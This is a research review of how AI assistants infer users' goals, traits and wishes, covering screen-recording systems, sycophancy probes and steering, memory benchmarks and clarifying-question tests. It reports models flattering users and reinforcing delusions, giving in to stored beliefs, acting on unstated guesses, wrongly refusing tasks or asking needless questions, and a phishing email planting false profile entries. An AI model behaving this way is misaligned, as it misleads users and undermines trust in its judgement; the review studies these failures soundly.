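In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to get a model small enough to run on a phone or in a browser to describe a user's goal without unsupported assumptions. A small model first summarises each step separately, using the screens before and after it for context. The summary has one field for what is on the screen and another for what the user did. The model tended to add guesses about the user's purpose, so the researchers gave it a third field for "speculative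 intent", which they discarded. A second model, fine-tuned on recorded tasks, turns the rest of each summary into a statement of the overall goal.

At first, this fine-tuning taught the second model to invent details. For example, if the recorded task was to buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh but the summaries mentioned only a ticket to Edinburgh, training on the full task would teach the model to add "earliest" without evidence. The researchers therefore used a large language model to remove from each training label any detail the summaries did not support.

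The researchers split each predicted goal into separate facts and checked them against the real task. Trimming the labels raised the share of predicted facts that were correct from 76% to 81%, but the share of real facts that the model recovered fell from 77% to 75%. This is good evidence that the choice of labels can make a trained model invent fewer facts, although 8% of the facts in the model's predictions still had no basis in the summaries.

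With this method, an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini scored 0.75 on the web tasks on an overall score combining these two measures, compared with 0.73 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without it. On phone tasks, the two scored almost the same. The people in these recordings were carrying out assigned tasks, and each web task took place on a single site, whereas real users switch between sites and change their goals. The method also produces only one goal, so it can't tell the user that two are equally likely.

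### Letting people correct the inferred goals

Long-term goals are even harder to infer from actions. In "What Are You Really Trying to Do?" (2026), Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues describe someone who compares the cost of living in another city and messages a partner about schools there. This person may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong, and more screenshots might not show which.

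The Tempo system groups what happens on the screen into actions, then recurring activities, then long-term goals. The user first answers twelve questions about their life and priorities. They can later reword, merge or remove the inferred goals, or move an activity from one goal to another, and all of Tempo's later inferences must be consistent with these changes.

Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week and then rated the goals it inferred for them. They rated 80% of the goals positively for accuracy, but versions without the questionnaire, or without both the questionnaire and the grouping, did about as well (79%). The questionnaire did raise the share of goals rated positively for reflecting people's priorities, from 73% to 87%. It also caused confident mistakes. One participant had to point out that they were not moving into a software engineering career.

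Participants then edited their goals in two different views. When the view linked goals to activities and actions, 93% felt they could see how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% when it showed only the screenshots behind each goal. The links make it easier to find an unsupported step. But all the editing took place in one session after the week ended, so the study doesn't show whether participants' corrections improved later inferences.

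Corrections are also imperfect labels of intention. Several participants accepted goals without checking the evidence because the goals felt validating. Another participant could tell that a goal was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself". Recording also changed how some people behaved. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so the behavior Tempo observed partly reflected how they wanted to appear.

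### Privacy and the limits of local processing

Continuous recording captures everything on the screen, including passwords, bank details and medical messages. Both GUMs and Tempo try to filter out information that the user wouldn't expect them to keep, based partly on what the user has shared before. In the email study, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another found a fairly high-confidence statement that treated the content of a phishing email as the participant's own interest. The sender had in effect added a false entry to the participant's profile, and an attacker could do this on purpose.

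Processing everything on the user's own device is the usual way to protect privacy, but most of these studies did not do so. Shaikh and colleagues ran the GUMs on servers they controlled. LongNAP's researchers trained the model on machines they managed but labelled the screenshots through Google's cloud. Tempo stored its images on participants' laptops and also sent them to Google's cloud for analysis.

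*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) showed that local processing is practical. Its assistant, Coco, uses a GUM as its long-term memory, and the part that watches the screen can run on a single consumer graphics card. Coco learns when to offer help based on whether the user accepts or dismisses its suggestions. In a week-long study with ten people, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.52 on a measure that balances unwanted suggestions against missed chances to help. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from Coco's learning and how much from people getting used to it. The score also measures whether help was welcome, not whether Coco understood what the person wanted.

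Local processing keeps screenshots away from outside companies, but not from anyone who can get into the device, such as an abusive partner. An employer could also use the same software to monitor staff. Sapkota and colleagues warn that an inferred set of goals may reveal more than any single screenshot, because it combines weeks of behaviour with an interpretation of the motives behind it. Users can pause the recording, but only if they remember it is on, and one of Tempo's participants completely forgot about it. Shao and colleagues say that a system that keeps learning from its user may reinforce bad habits, even if it runs locally.

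Keeping the data on the device also doesn't protect the other people whose messages appear on the screen. They may not know that software is analysing what they wrote, and the user's consent doesn't cover them. Yet their messages can be the most useful evidence. The participant who received the moving plan was impressed that Gumbo had identified their roommate and what the two of them could afford, even though half of their conversation wasn't in English. Filtering out the roommate's messages would have protected the roommate's privacy but removed much of what made the plan useful.

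## What models assume about the person they are talking to

A model can infer many things about a person from weeks of screenshots, but it also makes inferences from a single message. Suppose someone writes, "This plan won't backfire, will it? I'd hate to look stupid." The model has to infer whether the writer wants reassurance or a list of risks, and it can get this wrong even if it interprets the plan correctly. *ThoughtTrace* showed how hard it is to infer such unstated thoughts. The model may also assume the writer's age, gender or income, though the writer mentioned none of these.

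Models often flatter or agree with people who would be better served by an honest answer. This sycophancy could come from wrong assumptions about people's motives. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that models affirm people too readily because they underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance.

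### Asking models what they assume

In the method called Verbalized Assumptions, researchers ask a model what it assumes about the user. In the open-ended version, they told the model to "infer your top three possible mental models of User A" before replying, and to give each one a name, a description and a probability. One user had been parking in spaces reserved for expectant mothers and other groups, and wanted to know if this was really so bad. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed by excessive parking rules, 0.3 that they suspected they were wrong and wanted reassurance, and 0.2 that they resented social norms.

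The researchers did this for 500 messages from each of six collections. Three contain personal dilemmas, including Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The others contain trivia questions, questions that rest on false beliefs about cancer, and WildChat conversations, which represent ordinary use. For the dilemmas, the word "validation" appeared in 26% of the models' assumptions, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, at 12% to 16%. For WildChat, "validation" appeared in only 2%.

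In the structured version, the model scores nine possible assumptions from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores for five of them.

| Assumption about the user | Reddit disputes | Other requests for advice | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants information or guidance | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Wants validation | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Wants emotional support | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Wants an objective view | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
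| Is right | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

On personal dilemmas, the models scored the wish for information at least as high as the wish for validation, so they do recognise that people want information. It is less clear whether people also want the validation that the models attribute to them. Human annotators scored 90 of the messages and agreed moderately well with the largest models, at about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the annotators also had only the messages, so their agreement doesn't show what the writers wanted.

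Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to eight very long conversations in which chatbots had reinforced the delusions of six people. In the results from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the assumptions that the researchers linked to sycophancy, such as that the user wants emotional support, grew stronger as the conversations went on. In the results from Llama-70B, they grew weaker, perhaps because that model handles long texts badly.

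Stating an assumption did not make a model more careful. When the researchers asked for the scores first, the model's reply was about as sycophantic as usual or more so. A model that states an assumption without waiting for a correction may go on to act on it.

### Linking the answers to internal activity

A model's description of its user might have nothing to do with how it produces a reply. To look for a connection, Cheng and colleagues used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate something from a model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model represents a message as a long list of numbers, h. A probe uses it to predict the score for one assumption:

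predicted score = v · h + b

Here v holds a weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The researchers trained 63 probes on the activity of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o, Gemini or a Llama model assigned the scores that the probes learned to predict. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes' average for separating high scores from low ones was 0.81 to 0.85 for the larger model and 0.72 to 0.81 for the smaller.

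The researchers also used the weights to change the activity while the model wrote, a technique called steering. They added a multiple of v to h, as VisionToM does with its corrections. The formula guarantees that adding v raises the probe's predicted score and that subtracting it lowers the score. The replies changed too, which the formula does not guarantee. Strengthening assumptions such as a wish for emotional support generally made replies more validating and vaguer. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less validating and slightly more likely to question how the user saw the problem. Within the range the researchers used, steering lowered the replies' general quality, as scored by another model, by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy lowered that score by more than 50% in the worst case.

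Steering a model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more evasive, although the researchers had expected it to become less sycophantic. They suggest that a model steered away from this assumption gives its opinions more bluntly. Steering towards the assumption also made models more likely to accept a user's wrong answer to a trivia question, and worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer. Most of the other assumptions had little or no consistent effect on factual errors. This makes sense if the errors come from missing knowledge, which a change of assumption cannot supply.

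Cheng and colleagues use "assumption" as shorthand and do not claim that models have beliefs. They warn that a probe may detect wording that tends to accompany an assumption, or that something unidentified may cause both the assumption and the reply. Their results support this caution. Probes on the larger Llama's activity predicted GPT-4o's scores almost as well as Llama's own (0.82 against 0.85), as one would expect if the probes were partly detecting features of the message itself. When the researchers steered that model and asked for its assumptions again, its answers moved in the expected direction for only 17 of 27 probes, and for the smaller model, 15 of 36. The assumptions a model reports about its user are therefore useful for predicting its reply, but they do not reliably explain what produced it.

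### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues trace the assumption to the conversations between people from which models learn much of their language. People may want something different when they ask an AI the same question. To measure this "expectation gap", the researchers had GPT-4o write 48 pairs of questions and checked them by hand. In each pair, one question hints at a wish for reassurance, like the one about the plan, and the other asks for information on the same subject, such as the five most likely ways the plan could fail. Paid annotators then chose between informational support, esteem support (such as validation or encouragement) and emotional support. The table shows how often they chose esteem or emotional support.

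| Questions | Between people | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hinting at a wish for reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Asking for information | 20% | 23% |
| Reddit disputes | 68% | 54% |

If a model always answers the first kind of question with reassurance, it gives the wrong kind of support 6% of the time by the standards of human conversation and 42% of the time by the standards people apply to an AI. Adding more human conversation to the training data would give the model a more precise prior for the 94% pattern, but that prior would still be wrong for conversations with an AI, because the added data would not teach the model that the pattern changes with the listener.

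The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the two groups answered different questions. One group read "What kind of support is the asker primarily seeking?" The other imagined putting the question to an AI and read "What kind of support would you primarily expect?" Someone can want comfort without expecting an AI to provide it, so the wording may account for part of the difference. In a further test, annotators judged what the writer of a message wanted, and the researchers described the message either just as a message or as a user's message to an AI. The annotators again inferred a stronger wish for information and practical help when it was described as being for an AI. Some gap therefore probably exists, although nobody asked the people who wrote the messages what they wanted.

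The evidence that human conversation *causes* the sycophantic default is much weaker, because the researchers did not vary any model's training. Preference training could also explain the default. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, models will learn to agree, whatever conversations they were trained on earlier. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different mixtures of human and AI conversations, keep the preference training the same, and compare what the copies assume.

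Most people expected support in reply to the questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, even when the reply came from an AI. A model that gave no reassurance would therefore disappoint more of these people than it satisfied. A better reply might give an honest assessment kindly, or ask whether the person wants support or an assessment.

### Guessing who the user is

Models also infer characteristics of the person writing to them. In an early study, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of an open chatbot model and could read from it what the model had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

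A model's guess about a user can be wrong, so the user's real gender or age is a poor standard for checking whether a tool has read that guess correctly. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use what they call revealed beliefs, the assumptions about the user that show in the model's answers. For example, if a model is asked where to renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as someone who lives in Japan. The researchers then trained a second model, a decoder, to answer questions about the user from the first model's internal activity alone.

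The researchers tested the decoder for Llama 8B on real conversations whose users had stated their gender. It matched the stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama's answers when asked directly. It more often matched the assumption that follow-up requests to Llama revealed (73%), as a tool for finding mistaken assumptions should. These figures cover only conversations in which two follow-up requests revealed the same assumption.

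Direct questions worked much worse with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It named the right gender in 26% of cases when it could answer freely and 6% when it had to choose from a list, compared with 47% for the decoder. The larger model may have withheld more guesses because gender is a sensitive characteristic. This is a problem for Verbalized Assumptions, which depends on direct questions, although a wish for validation is a less sensitive subject than gender.

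Models make some guesses about the user without any evidence. When researchers asked Llama to write a story about "me", the main character was almost always female, and models tend to assume that users are in the United States. Other guesses rest on statistics. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) studied what four open models infer from a user's name or occupation. The inferred gender and class followed American figures on how many women work in each occupation and what it pays. Such a guess may be right for most nurses but wrong for the nurse who is asking. It may also last, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a model's representation of a characteristic the user had disclosed faded very little over five or more turns.

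Laboratory tests can make a model's guesses about the user look easier to detect than they are. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) and similar studies plant cues about the user in a message and train probes to detect what the model infers from them. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such probes and tested them on natural conversations. For Llama 8B, the F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70.

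### Does knowing more about a user help?

An assistant that remembers its user should need to guess less. If it has stored that someone is vegetarian, it can suggest a suitable recipe without asking. But what it remembers also gives it more to base assumptions on, and several recent studies have measured this effect.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a short profile that a model had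 extracted from those conversations. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when context was added.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
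| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile raised sycophancy far more than the full conversations it was drawn from. The profile contained no extra information, but it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also raised the sycophancy rate, by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, which suggests that knowledge of the student was not the main cause. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to the rate.

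The results were different for political questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Giving the models the conversations had no significant effect on its own. The explanations moved closer to a student's views, by up to half a point, only when the model could infer those views accurately. A more accurate picture of the user can therefore make a model more likely to tell people what they already think.

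*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases. Each case paired a question with 4 to 16 stored facts about an invented user. In 200 cases, some of the facts were irrelevant and the model was supposed to ignore them. In another 200, the question needed an objective answer, but the facts included a belief or trait that might lead the model to agree with the user. The last 100 could be answered well only by using the stored facts. The table gives failure rates for four of the models and the median for all 18.

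| Model | Used irrelevant facts | Gave in to stored beliefs | Failed to use helpful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Memory clearly helped in the cases designed for it, where Claude Opus 4.5 used the facts properly 98% of the time. The first two columns don't show rates in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail and, in these two groups, counted a case as a failure if any of three replies went wrong. When they swapped the stored facts at random between cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. Switching memory off also made models much less sycophantic, so the stored facts caused a large part of the problem. One common mistake was applying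 the user's characteristics to someone else the question was about.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with and without memory on 1,700 questions based on long conversations. Scores for avoiding excessive personalisation were 26% to 61% lower with memory, depending on the model and the memory system. Part of this drop is inevitable, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can't bring up personal details where they don't belong. But memory also made assistants easier to mislead. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, and its score for rejecting invented memories of things the user had never mentioned fell from 68 to between 22 and 27.

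The memory systems contributed to the problem by retrieving facts even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The more elaborate systems did more harm than a simple search of past conversations. This was true of both the system that recalled facts best and the one that recalled them worst, so good recall does not cause the problem.

Filtering the stored facts makes models use fewer irrelevant ones, but it also makes them miss helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the facts that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, use of irrelevant facts fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful facts 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having another model choose the facts cut the use of irrelevant facts to 31% and raised the failure to use helpful ones only from 19% to 27%. It left sycophancy almost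 unchanged, perhaps because a stored belief can be highly relevant to a question and still be a bad reason to agree with the user.

More data about a user can resolve some questions but also cause new errors. If a model has stored that a user is vegetarian, it can suggest a better recipe, but it might also assume that the user's friend is vegetarian when asked about the friend's dinner party. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggest that developers can reduce such errors, though even GPT-5.2 followed stored beliefs in most of the cases designed to make it do so.

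### Showing users the system's picture of them

Developers could at least let people see and correct a model's assumptions about them. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard beside the chat that shows the model's current guess about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with its confidence in each. Users can change a guess they think is wrong. General User Models make this easier in one respect, because their inferences are already plain sentences. For stored memories, Jain and colleagues suggest keeping the profile visible, marking which details influenced each reply, and letting people choose how much personalisation they want.

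Marking the details matters because a model can misuse a correct profile. A user who checks the entry "vegetarian" will find nothing to correct, and only a note beside the answer about the friend's party would reveal the mistake. People may also judge their own profiles poorly, like the Tempo users who accepted goals because the goals felt validating.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes going further with Latent Mirror, an untested design that would let people trace a model's assumptions about them to past conversations and change those assumptions inside the model. In a controlled study in *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants saw predictions drawn from a model's internal activity, but the predictions were about the personality of a chatbot they were designing. The study therefore doesn't show how people respond to seeing what a model assumes about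 them.

A display of this kind is useful only if changing it changes the model's replies. When Choi and colleagues adjusted Llama's activity using a decoder that read a single layer, the decoder's output indicated that the belief had changed, but the model's behavior stayed the same. A decoder that read every layer worked much better. Changing one belief can also change others. Holmov and colleagues switched a chosen belief about the user in 78% of Llama's answers, but 37% of its answers about other characteristics changed as well. A user who corrected their income might unknowingly change what the model assumes about their age or education.

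Some of these beliefs also affect safety. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the intentions it attributes to the user, and that changing this belief changes whether the model refuses, even when the request stays the same. A control that lets users correct false suspicions would therefore also let dishonest users remove justified ones. Developers could show users these inferences and let them change only some, but a person wrongly judged to be dangerous would then need another way to correct the mistake.

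## Deciding when to ask and when to act

A display of a model's assumptions lets users correct them afterwards. The model could prevent many of them by asking first, but each question takes the user's time, and an assistant that asks about everything hands the work back. Tests therefore have to count two kinds of error:

missed-question rate = requests that needed a question but got none / all requests that needed one

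needless-question rate = clear requests that got a question / all clear requests

Suppose a user makes ten requests, and four of them lack an essential detail.

| System | Questions on the 4 incomplete requests | Questions on the 6 clear requests | Missed-question rate | Needless-question rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 4 | 6 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
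| Asks selectively | 3 | 1 | 25% | 17% | 80% |

The system that always asks never has to guess, but it is a poor assistant because it asks the user six unnecessary questions. The system that never asks makes more correct decisions only because most of these requests were clear. If eight of the ten had lacked a detail, always asking would have scored 80% and never asking 20%.

Neither error rate measures whether a system disclosed its guesses. The missed-question rate counts an agent that compresses the figure and adds "I assumed you meant file size" the same as one that compresses it and says nothing, so a missed question is not always an unwarranted assumption.

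### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Wrong guesses can waste a lot of work in programming, where an agent may change many files before anyone looks at the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 problem reports from 12 Python projects. Each report comes with tests that show whether a repair works, and human reviewers had judged that the report contained enough information. GPT-4o then wrote a vaguer version of each report, often without the error messages and code.

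In the first experiment, the agents received the vague report and had to question a simulated user who had the full one. The answers raised success rates by up to 74% in relative terms over the vague report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with full reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

That experiment forced the agents to ask. In the second experiment, they received either the full or the vague report and could decide whether to ask. Neutral instructions told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest version told them questions were critical to success. The table shows both error rates in percent.

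| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strongest | Needless, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The strongest instructions made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often about both kinds of report, so it largely replaced missed questions with unnecessary ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made both errors less often, which is evidence of better judgement rather than just a greater readiness to ask. Llama asked about almost everything, and DeepSeek asked less when told to ask more. Qwen never asked, although it had used the answers well when the first experiment forced it to ask.

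These vague reports should have been easy to recognise, because they contained fewer concrete details than incomplete reports from real users. Agents may therefore miss even more gaps in practice. However, the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking also counted as missing the gap.

Studying the code before asking questions can be a good strategy. The two Claude Sonnet models did this, then asked only about what they could not find. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions per report and Qwen asked 6.0, but the answers gave them almost the same amount of new information. Some of Qwen's questions were about details it could have found in the code. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem would be unlikely to know.

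Tests of the finished repair don't show how an agent filled the gaps in a vague report. When Qwen worked from such reports without asking questions, it sometimes correctly supplied the missing facts from its own knowledge, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues think may have inflated its score. The tests give a correct guess full credit, even if the agent had no evidence for it and never mentioned it.

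### When the detail is earlier in the conversation

An assistant doesn't need to ask for a detail missing from the latest message if it came up earlier in the conversation. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 57 models on this problem. Its benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations based on patterns in real users' logs. Each contains four tasks for an assistant that can use tools such as weather services. The user may leave out a detail given earlier, refer to it with a pronoun, or rely on something said more than two turns before.

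A quarter of the 1,024 tasks require a clarifying question. The others require one tool call, several tool calls or just a reply. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some leading models handled correctly.

| Model | Question needed | Only a reply needed | One tool call needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 52.3 | 94.9 | 56.6 |
| o1 | 48.1 | 93.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 86.7 | 55.1 |
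| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| Grok-4 | 33.6 | 66.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 84.4 | 46.1 |

Models often made a tool call when they should have asked a question. Yu and colleagues suggest that earlier replies influence later ones, so a model that has just used a tool tends to use one again. Accuracy fell by up to 30% as conversations switched more often between types of task.

In the paper's best-known result, no model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. The rate is this low partly because a model must get all four tasks right. Gemini 2.0 Thinking handled 61% of single tasks correctly, and a model with that accuracy would get four independent tasks right about 14% of the time (0.61⁴).

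The models also made different kinds of mistakes. The published percentages imply that Gemini 2.0 Thinking wrongly refused 98 tasks, and that it chose the wrong tool or acted without necessary information in 32. Grok-4 wrongly refused 19 tasks and made one of the other two mistakes in 123. These figures don't measure how often the models asked needless questions, because a refusal is not a clarifying question, but they show a similar trade-off between holding back and acting too soon. All these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

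### Stricter tests and better judgement

Several benchmarks from 2026 focus more on the quality of questions. *ClarEval* (2026) modifies HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by removing the goal or a necessary condition, or by making a term ambiguous. It tests eleven coding agents and lowers their scores for redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

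*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents that build new software for a simulated client. The agent first questions the client over one or more rounds, and another model checks that each reply is accurate and answers only what was asked. This makes it harder to get all the requirements with one generic question, which agents can do with less strict simulated users. The agent then builds the software without further guidance. The benchmark scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from whether the software passes its tests, so researchers can tell whether an agent failed to find out what the client wanted or knew but programmed badly.

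*SWE-Clar*'s design favours asking first, because an agent gets no credit for building a quick draft, listing its assumptions and inviting corrections. A real client could look at such a draft and correct it.

*CONTRA* (2026) tests whether a question is worth asking before putting it to the user. The method proposes possible questions and drops any that are irrelevant or already answered. It then writes and runs programs based on different answers to each remaining question. If the programs behave differently, the answer matters. For example, in a program that sorts customers' names, the treatment of capital letters can change the result, but variable names can't.

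With a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the highest F1 score of the methods compared on ClarifyCodeBench, with each of four coding agents. Missed questions and needless questions both lower this score. CONTRA also scored higher than Claude Code and OpenHands, two widely used coding agents, when all three ran on the same language model. However, the method overlooks differences between programs that behave identically, such as one being much easier to maintain, which a user may care about.

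Training can improve an agent's decision about whether to ask or act. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent and tested it on IN3, a collection of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions, a missed-question rate of 14.4%. It made the right decision on 83.95% of all instructions. If the two kinds had been equally common, its needless-question rate would have been about 18%. Other methods asked questions on vague instructions at similar rates but differed considerably in how often they made the right decision, so a high rate of questions on vague requests is poor evidence of good judgement.

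Deciding when to ask is also a separate skill from choosing what to ask. In their later training experiment on software repair, Vijayvargiya and colleagues limited the model to a single round of questions because they wanted to learn what makes a question useful. Their gains are therefore little evidence about whether the model could recognize when not to ask.

### What agents do in ordinary use

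Benchmark designers decide in advance which requests need a clarifying question, but nobody labels requests this way in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped and why people interrupted it. Claude itself classified 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
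|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other details for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
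| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the interruptions in the first row probably happened because Claude went ahead without asking for information it needed. Others may have happened because the user noticed an ordinary programming error. Some of Claude's questions may also have been unnecessary. The figures therefore don't measure either error rate.

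Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. But complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a random, fixed share of its decisions would produce the same pattern.

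New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to prefer correcting the agent as it works to approving every step in advance. This works only if they are watching, but the longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

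Most single actions can be undone. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. A wrong assumption can also take a lot of effort to correct even if every step is reversible, because an agent may have done 45 minutes of work based on it.

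### What developers want their models to do

Developers' policies describe what models should do, which may differ from what they actually do. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but its figures from Claude Code don't show how much of the agent's behaviour results from this training.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It includes the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask questions where appropriate and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

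OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, the model should also distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

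The revised Model Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. This criticism seems to apply to the invoice example, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. An invoice 10% higher than usual would be a harder test. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI has moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override.

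Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI saying that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The policy therefore does not show how often the models ask questions or disclose their guesses.

### Asking first or stating an assumption

Asking first makes the most sense when a wrong guess would do lasting harm or spoil much of the later work. A short answer at the start can save hours, and the user doesn't have to find the mistake in a finished product. The case for going ahead is that most guesses about small details are right, and some people, like the essay writer, find it easier to react to a draft than to answer questions. If the agent also states its assumption and can easily undo what it did, the user can still correct a wrong guess.

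The choice can be expressed as a comparison of expected costs:

cost of asking = time lost to the question

cost of a silent guess = p × L

cost of a stated guess = reading time + p × [n × E + (1 − n) × L]

Here p is the probability that the guess is wrong, and n is the probability that the user reads the note and spots the mistake. E is the loss from correcting the mistake early, and L is the loss from discovering it late.

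Suppose an agent preparing a sales report doesn't know whether "last quarter" refers to the calendar year or the company's financial year. In this invented example, its best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking a question takes five minutes and reading a note takes half a minute. Correcting a mistake takes four minutes if it is found early and 60 if it is found late. The table gives the expected time for each choice in minutes.

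| Situation | Ask | Guess silently | State the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, and the user would spot 90% of mistakes | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Easy to undo, but the user would spot only half | 5 | 12 | 6.9 |
| The same, but the user is away for an hour | 60 | 12 | 6.9 |
| The agent emails the report to customers at once | 5 | 12 | 12.5 |

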